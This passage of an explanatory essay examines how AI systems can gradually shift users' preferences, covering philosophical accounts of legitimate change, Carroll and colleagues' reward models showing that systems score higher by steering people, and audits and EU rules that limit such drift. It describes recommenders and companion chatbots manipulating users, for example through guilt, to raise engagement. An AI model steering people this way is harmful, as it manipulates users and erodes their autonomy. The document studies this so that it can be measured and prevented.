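Approving a change only if both the earlier and later selves favour it would rule out Ruth's change, because the earlier Ruth objects, but Pettigrew shows that this rule would still allow some bad changes. In his example, someone slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless and values both lives highly. Once he is a parent, he still ranks parenthood higher, so both selves favour the choice, but he now values both lives very little.

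Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves, with the current self deciding for all of them. Each self scores a whole life by its own values, and the current self takes a weighted average of the scores. An influence is legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after it happens. The current self must give every other self some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent, but may give less to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

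The table applies this to Ruth. The scores are invented, and the weights come from Pettigrew's examples, with three quarters for her current self and one quarter for her future self. If Ruth keeps confiding in her friends, her values stay the same and that life scores 80.

| How Ruth would change | Earlier self's score for the chatbot life | Later self's score for it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
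| She becomes content | 40 | 90 | 52.5 |
| She becomes devoted to the chatbot | 40 | 250 | 92.5 |
| She likes the idea, then everything seems duller | 85 | 30 | 71 |

In the top row, the change is not legitimate. It would be legitimate only if the later self had more than four fifths of the weight. The bottom row resembles the case of the unhappy parent. Even if the later Ruth valued life with her friends at only 20, and so favoured the chatbot at both times, the average for the chatbot life would still be below 80.

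The middle row is more troubling. The earlier Ruth is unchanged, but the chatbot life now comes out ahead because the later Ruth loves it so much. Pettigrew accepts a result like this for a man who doesn't want children but would adore one if he adopted. Applied to an AI system, the same reasoning makes a more thorough influence easier to justify. Ruth could resist this result by giving little weight to a self she finds alien, but the verdict would then depend more on the weights than on anything the chatbot did.

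Few people have chosen such weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and from their past choices. If someone hasn't set any, he would permit a nudge only with strong evidence of how that person would set them, because otherwise a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, would be shaping people's goals for them. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reset their weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. With slow drift, if Ruth reset her weights every month and always gave her current self the most weight, preferences the chatbot had already changed would count for more and more.

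### Reflection, and how the change came about

One could ask what Ruth would conclude if she thought carefully about the change, instead of counting selves. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to keep people's changing values "reflectively endorsed", among other conditions. The philosopher Donald Bruckner uses a similar standard to defend many adaptive preferences as rational. An injured footballer who comes to love coaching has adjusted to the options he has left. If he stands by the new preference when he thinks it over, nothing seems wrong with it. Ruth might likewise stand by her change because she thinks she sleeps better now and no longer wears her friends out.

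It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. Someone who reflects for only a few minutes may endorse contradictory preferences, but nobody can consider every relevant fact. Some philosophers therefore appeal to an ideal observer, who is "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Carroll and colleagues doubt that a real person could reach that state or that a developer could consult someone who had.

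A more attainable standard, which Pettigrew takes from Gerald Dworkin, requires people to endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how those ends formed. Yet the man whom a nudge turned into a happy parent would meet this standard because he reflects with the values the nudge gave him. Ruth would also reflect with her changed values, and she would now probably do so with the chatbot.

Judging how Ruth's preferences changed avoids relying on any version of her for the verdict. Only this approach can distinguish between two people who share her old and new preferences but have very different grounds for complaint. One might have tried the chatbot out of curiosity, compared it with her friends and gradually changed her mind. The other might have stayed late every night because the chatbot made her feel guilty about leaving.

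Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a process that could give a changed preference some authority. An aspirant works to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand, like someone who takes a music class to learn to love music. Callard argues that this can be rational, even though the student's reasons are incomplete until they have acquired the value. The later self then finishes something the earlier self began. Someone who came to prefer a chatbot without setting out to can't defend the change this way. That doesn't prove that anyone wronged them, since many good friendships and hobbies also begin by accident.

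Paul sees value in the discovery itself. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage from her book in which living authentically partly involves finding out what one's choices are like and living with the preferences that result, even if one's well-being suffers somewhat. This is a better defence of someone who knew they were making a choice about their life than of Ruth, who thought she was asking about recipes.

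The main objection to judging the process is that there is no agreed list of legitimate processes. Pettigrew points out that family, friends and the media shape everyone's values, and Kanwal and Tran add that schools and public health campaigns do so on purpose. Pettigrew writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. A fair process can also end badly. Ruth might have chosen the chatbot openly and with full information, and still have nobody to drive her home from hospital.

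### Turning the answers into objectives

Developers who train an AI system to satisfy people's preferences have to rely on one of these judges, even if they don't choose it deliberately. Carroll and colleagues examine the consequences using a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system takes an action a, which can change both. The probability that the next states are s′ and θ′ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The person's rating of what happened is R_θ(s, a, s′), with the subscript showing that the same event can get a different rating if θ is different.

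Training usually aims to maximise the sum of the ratings over a horizon of H steps. When preferences can change, that sum is undefined until someone decides which θ to use for each rating.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers can apply to Ruth's case. At each step, the system either steers her towards the chatbot, which gives her the changed preferences by the next step, or does nothing, which returns her to the original ones.

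| | System does nothing | System steers her |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the original Ruth | 10 | −100 |
| Rating by the changed Ruth | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, starting with the original Ruth, the totals depend on whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | Total if the system never steers | Total if it always steers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 30 | 300 |
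| Ruth as she was at the start | 30 | −300 |

If Ruth rates each step by her preferences at the time, her first objection lowers the system's score by 100 points, but her later approval more than makes up for it. A stronger objection would only delay this. If the original Ruth rated steering at −10,000, steering would still raise the system's total score from the 113th step on, which is less than four months at one step a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for irreversible preference changes. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, the system scores best over a long enough horizon by causing the change.

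Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a good rating at first but later makes readers distrust the site, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would lead the system to do with the original Ruth over three steps.

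| Objective | Ratings that count | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her current ones at each step | Steers her | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Steers her | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Leaves her alone | Can lock in her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
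| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step ahead | Leaves her alone, but would keep steering her if she had already changed | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of her | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
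| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Using the initial preferences looks safe in Ruth's case only because the developer consulted her early. If the developer had first asked her after she changed, the system would keep steering her, and would steer her away from her friends again if she began to return to them. Asking her again every year might not help, since she would repeat the preference that the system had maintained.

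The initial-reward objective doesn't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even when it detects that he now hates it, because only his original ratings count. The natural shifts objective has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

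ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal for avoiding such outcomes. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those plans, the system picks one that can't be made better for any version without becoming worse for another. ParetoUD extends the idea of asking people both before and after a nudge. It rules out steering Ruth, because her original self prefers inaction.

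The objective doesn't always lead to inaction. Suppose the system could also help Ruth arrange an evening with friends, which would leave her original preferences unchanged. The original Ruth rates this at 20 and the changed Ruth at −50. Both prefer it to inaction, which they rate at 10 and −100, so the system would help, even though the changed Ruth would rather it steered her to the chatbot. But the more versions of a person there are, and the more they disagree, the fewer plans they will all prefer to inaction. A tutor or therapist who needed the approval of every possible future version of a client could do little to help.

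Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will suit every case, and they use another example to show why. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for her tired self. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so someone who would nudge Diana but protect Bob must be relying on something other than the ratings, such as how the change comes about or which state better represents the person.

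As one extension, the researchers suggest letting people rate the move from one set of preferences to another, as well as what happens under each. Ruth could then object to being steered into loving a chatbot, however much she would enjoy it afterwards. But the changed Ruth might rate the same move highly, so the developer would still have to decide whose rating to use.

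## How cumulative influence could be measured and limited

A test that checks each interaction separately can pass every step of a long drift because it doesn't measure the total change. Tests that cover a whole period of use compare how people's preferences develop while they use a system against a baseline. These tests differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

| Test | What it measures | What it compares with |
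|---|---|---|
| Forecast from logs | The shift a recommender would cause if a company released it | Simulated users of a random feed |
| Influence budget | How far preferences are from the baseline at each moment, and the total over time | A reference system, or minimal intervention |
| Long-running control group | The average shift after months or years | Randomly chosen people without the system, or with an unmodified version |
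| Personal records and breaks | How far one person has moved, and what remains when the influence stops | The person's own earlier answers |

### Forecasting a shift before release

The 2022 method by Carroll and colleagues starts with logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked, then follows five steps.

1. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. In the paper, people are more likely to pick an item if it suits their current preferences or fills more of the list.
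2. Train a neural network to estimate each person's preferences over time. Nobody can observe these directly, so the network learns by predicting, through the assumed rule, what the person picked next.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the simulated person picks something, and the pick becomes part of the history from which the network estimates their next preferences.
4. Run the simulation again with a recommender that picks items at random. The researchers call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
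5. Take the items people chose under the new recommender, and compare how much they value them with how much they would have valued them if their preferences had developed naturally.

If xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ the person's preferences at that point and nₜ their natural preferences, the gap is the average over simulated users of

Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ),

where each product measures how well the item suits the preferences. A large gap means that people have come to like things they otherwise wouldn't have.

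The same calculation can limit the shift. The researchers trained a recommender on how well its items suited people's initial and natural preferences, as well as how much people valued the items at the time, with equal weight on all three.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The users became more predictable, and so more profitable to recommend to, if their tastes moved to certain regions. The table gives the results for a recommender that planned ahead.

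| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural ones | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty cut the gap between current and natural preferences from 8.58 to 0.71. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, but few companies would accept that loss voluntarily.

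Those figures assume full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed. When the researchers evaluated the same recommenders with a model learned from 7,500 logged histories, the penalised one still ranked higher, but the other's estimated gap was 3.53 instead of 8.58. An auditor who relied on that estimate and allowed a gap of up to 5 would have passed the recommender that shifted users' preferences most. The method therefore looks more useful for choosing between two versions than for setting a pass mark.

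The forecast can also fail if the assumed link between preferences and choices is wrong, or if the new recommender shows people things unlike anything in the logs. Preferences also respond to news, friends and beliefs that no log contains. The penalty applies to any departure from the natural path, so it would count against a recommender that taught someone to love difficult music.

### Capping the distance and the total

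Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a system must respect whatever else it is trying to achieve. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t. The gap from the baseline is

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ with the baseline),

where d is a measure of distance and the averages run over the ways things might turn out. The system must satisfy both

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

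Suppose a reader would want to watch 10 minutes of short clips a night without an app's influence. The app raises this by one minute a night for four nights, then holds it at 14 minutes. Let δ be 5 minutes and B be 100.

| Night | Gap that night (limit 5) | Running total (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 26 | 4 | 98 |
| 27 | 4 | 102 |

Every night is within the cap, but the total exceeds the budget on night 27.

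Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, which is more useful against slow drift. If the app kept adding a minute every night, it would break the cap on the sixth night. A true speed limit would cap how much the gap from the baseline could change from one night to the next. If that limit were two minutes a night, all hundred steps to 110 minutes would be within it, and only the budget would stop the drift, on night 14.

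Even a shift that stays at four minutes uses another four units of the budget every night, so a long-term user will exhaust any fixed budget. Starting a new budget each year solves this, provided the auditor doesn't also reset the baseline.

Averaging the possible outcomes before measuring the distance creates another loophole. An app that is equally likely to move the reader 20 minutes towards clips or 20 minutes away from them has an average effect of zero, so it uses none of its budget. Measuring the distance for each outcome first and then averaging would give 20 minutes.

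Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the baseline or the measure of distance. Distance is hard to measure because preferences exist at different levels, so someone has to decide how many minutes of watching clips count as much as caring less about one's friends.

### Keeping a control group for years

A company could randomly keep some users off a system, or on an unmodified version of it, and after a few years compare their preferences with those of other users. This comparison doesn't require a theory of how preferences change.

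The choice of control group determines what the comparison measures. If the control group has no chatbot, the comparison measures the effect of having one. If the control group keeps an unmodified version, the comparison measures only the effect of later changes, such as a warmer tone, and misses any slant that both versions share. Li and colleagues suggest varying one feature at a time, such as how the system uses memory, and reporting exactly which configuration people used.

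Small shifts require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of s standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

15.7(1 − c²)/s²

people, where c is the correlation between people's answers before and after the period. Asking beforehand helps because it removes differences between people that already existed.

| Correlation between earlier and later answers | People per group to detect 0.03 SD | To detect 0.1 SD |
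|---|---|---|
| No earlier survey | 17,400 | 1,570 |
| 0.56 | 12,000 | 1,080 |
| 0.89 | 3,600 | 330 |

The bottom row roughly matches the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved over a few months. Over longer periods the correlation will probably fall. For example, the breadth of Spotify users' listening correlated at only 0.56 with its level a year earlier. Even 17,400 people would be under 0.02% of users on a service with 100 million, so a large company could easily spare them, though a small one could not.

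These figures assume that the control group avoids the influence. If half of its members use a rival chatbot with the same effect, the difference between the groups halves to 0.015 SD and the required sample quadruples to about 70,000 per group. People in the control group may also pick up the influence from friends who use the system. The researchers need to keep surveying people who leave the service.

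Comparing heavy users with light users is no substitute for random assignment, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Li and colleagues point out that the updated report of the 28-day ChatGPT trial linked worse outcomes to heavier use but not to the randomly assigned conditions.

Because averages can hide large changes in individuals, researchers should compare the spread of answers in the two groups as well.

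### Looking back and taking breaks

People can keep their own record of their preferences. Someone who starts using a companion app might write down how many evenings a month they want to spend with friends and whom they would call after bad news, then read the answers a year later. Concrete questions are best because they leave less room for reinterpretation. A written record also protects against faulty memory. In the 2023 writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, using a slanted assistant changed what people remembered thinking beforehand.

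The record measures drift, but it doesn't show how much of it the AI induced, or whether the earlier or the later self should judge the change. It does let someone notice a change they couldn't have seen in any single evening and ask what caused it.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose habits that could help people notice drift earlier. A user might stop when they notice they are asking the same question in new words, ask for the best counterargument, or wait a set time before acting on advice about something important. These proposals are untested. Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect, so awareness alone may not be enough.

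A break can help show whether a preference depends on continued exposure. It also limits accumulation, mostly by reducing the number of pushes. In the model with a weekly push of 1 point, taking every fourth week off reduces the year's total from 52 points to 39 if nothing fades. With 90% weekly retention, the long-run shift falls from 10 points to between 7 and 8.

A short break from an app can falsely reassure or falsely alarm its user. If a shift in preference keeps 83% of its size each month, a week away removes only about 4% of it, so someone who still wants the app after a week has learned little about whether the wish would last. Someone who feels miserable without it may be missing a routine that would be easy to replace. Breaks also remove benefits along with harms. Kanwal and Tran note that people who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment reported greater well-being but followed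 the news less.

Companies could add records and breaks to their products, but a record detailed enough to reveal drift would also be useful for manipulating the user. Li and colleagues warn that checking for harmful patterns must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend getting consent, collecting as little data as possible and limiting how long it is kept. Keeping the record on the user's device, where the recommender can't learn from it, would reduce the risk of manipulation.

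### Whether any baseline is neutral

All these tests face the objection that no baseline is neutral. Kanwal and Tran themselves write that systems that structure interaction "are never neutral", because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. A random feed reflects its catalogue, so if 70% of the items are short clips, users will see mostly short clips. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the random feed also moved people's tastes, but towards a different region from the one the trained recommenders favoured. People without a chatbot are still influenced by newspapers, advertisers and relatives, and these influences also helped to form the preferences in people's earlier recorded answers.

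Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is also a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. For example, a system that helped a gambler stop wanting to gamble would have a large induced shift, even though the change was good for the gambler.

A baseline doesn't have to be neutral or good to be useful. It only has to allow a clear comparison, such as how people's preferences would differ if they used last year's version. Medical researchers compare a new drug with a placebo or with the existing treatment, and the two comparisons give different but informative results. Whether the difference is welcome is a separate judgement. Kanwal and Tran similarly aim to govern influence responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality, and want designers to state their choices openly.

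Measuring the shift in a person's preferences against several baselines makes it harder to pick a convenient one. Suppose a person would want 15 minutes of clips a night with no app, 30 with a random feed and 45 with a rival's app. If they want 110 minutes with the app under review, the shift is 95, 80 or 65 minutes, which is large against every baseline. If they want 50, the shift is 35, 20 or 5 minutes, and an auditor should report that the verdict depends on the baseline.

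Comparing an AI system with a baseline doesn't help when all the available baselines share the same slant. Writing assistants from different companies mostly lean the same way on contested topics, so comparing one with another would hide much of their influence. This is a reason to set up control groups of people who don't use such systems before almost everyone does.

### Manipulation and accumulated harm in EU law

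The European Union's AI Act also relies on a baseline. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harmfully distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

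Neither provision mentions gradual influence, but the Act's preamble does. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" among the significant harms that justify a ban. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create obligations by themselves.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include cumulative effects among the factors that determine how severe a harm is, and note that psychological harm may build up without being immediately apparent. Short-term, reversible effects may count as less significant "unless they occur frequently". A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that each effect was small and easy to undo.

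But a system that causes accumulated harm is banned only if it also uses one of the listed techniques, and the guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion. The app that offers one more minute of clips each night would probably not be banned, since it makes an open offer and a lost taste for books is unlikely to count as significant harm. A companion chatbot that uses guilt to keep people talking is more likely to be banned. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour.

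The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban, though, if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published the guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all the EU's official languages since July 2025. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation added two more prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026.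 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the existing guidelines don't cover these.

In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said the rules for enforcing the AI Act's bans would start to apply on 2 August 2026, so cases have had little time to test the bans. The Commission concluded that the bans already cover the most harmful forms of addictive design and may also cover manipulative or exploitative companion chatbots. It will keep monitoring both.

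The evidence behind that review was poorly suited to finding drift. The Commission analysed 3,791 reported incidents from a database that relies mostly on media coverage, and the media rarely report gradual changes in one person's wishes. The Commission also points to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their algorithms. Platforms could use long-running control groups to assess those risks.

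### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both address reliance more directly than the AI Act does. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec. The section discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and says the model should support users' connections with other people even if those users see it as a companion. The Model Spec also says the model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

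Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection; for example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution recommends that Claude provide that support while helping them find other sources. It also suggests treating it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

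These rules cover influence that is neither deceptive nor seriously harmful, which the AI Act mostly leaves alone. But neither document limits how far a user's preferences may move or sets a baseline for measuring that movement. The standard of endorsement on reflection also doesn't specify whether the person should reflect before or after the change. A model that can't remember earlier conversations is unlikely to notice that someone has stopped mentioning their friends. The developer could detect such changes by testing the model over months of use with a comparison group, but the rules for the model's behaviour don't require this testing.
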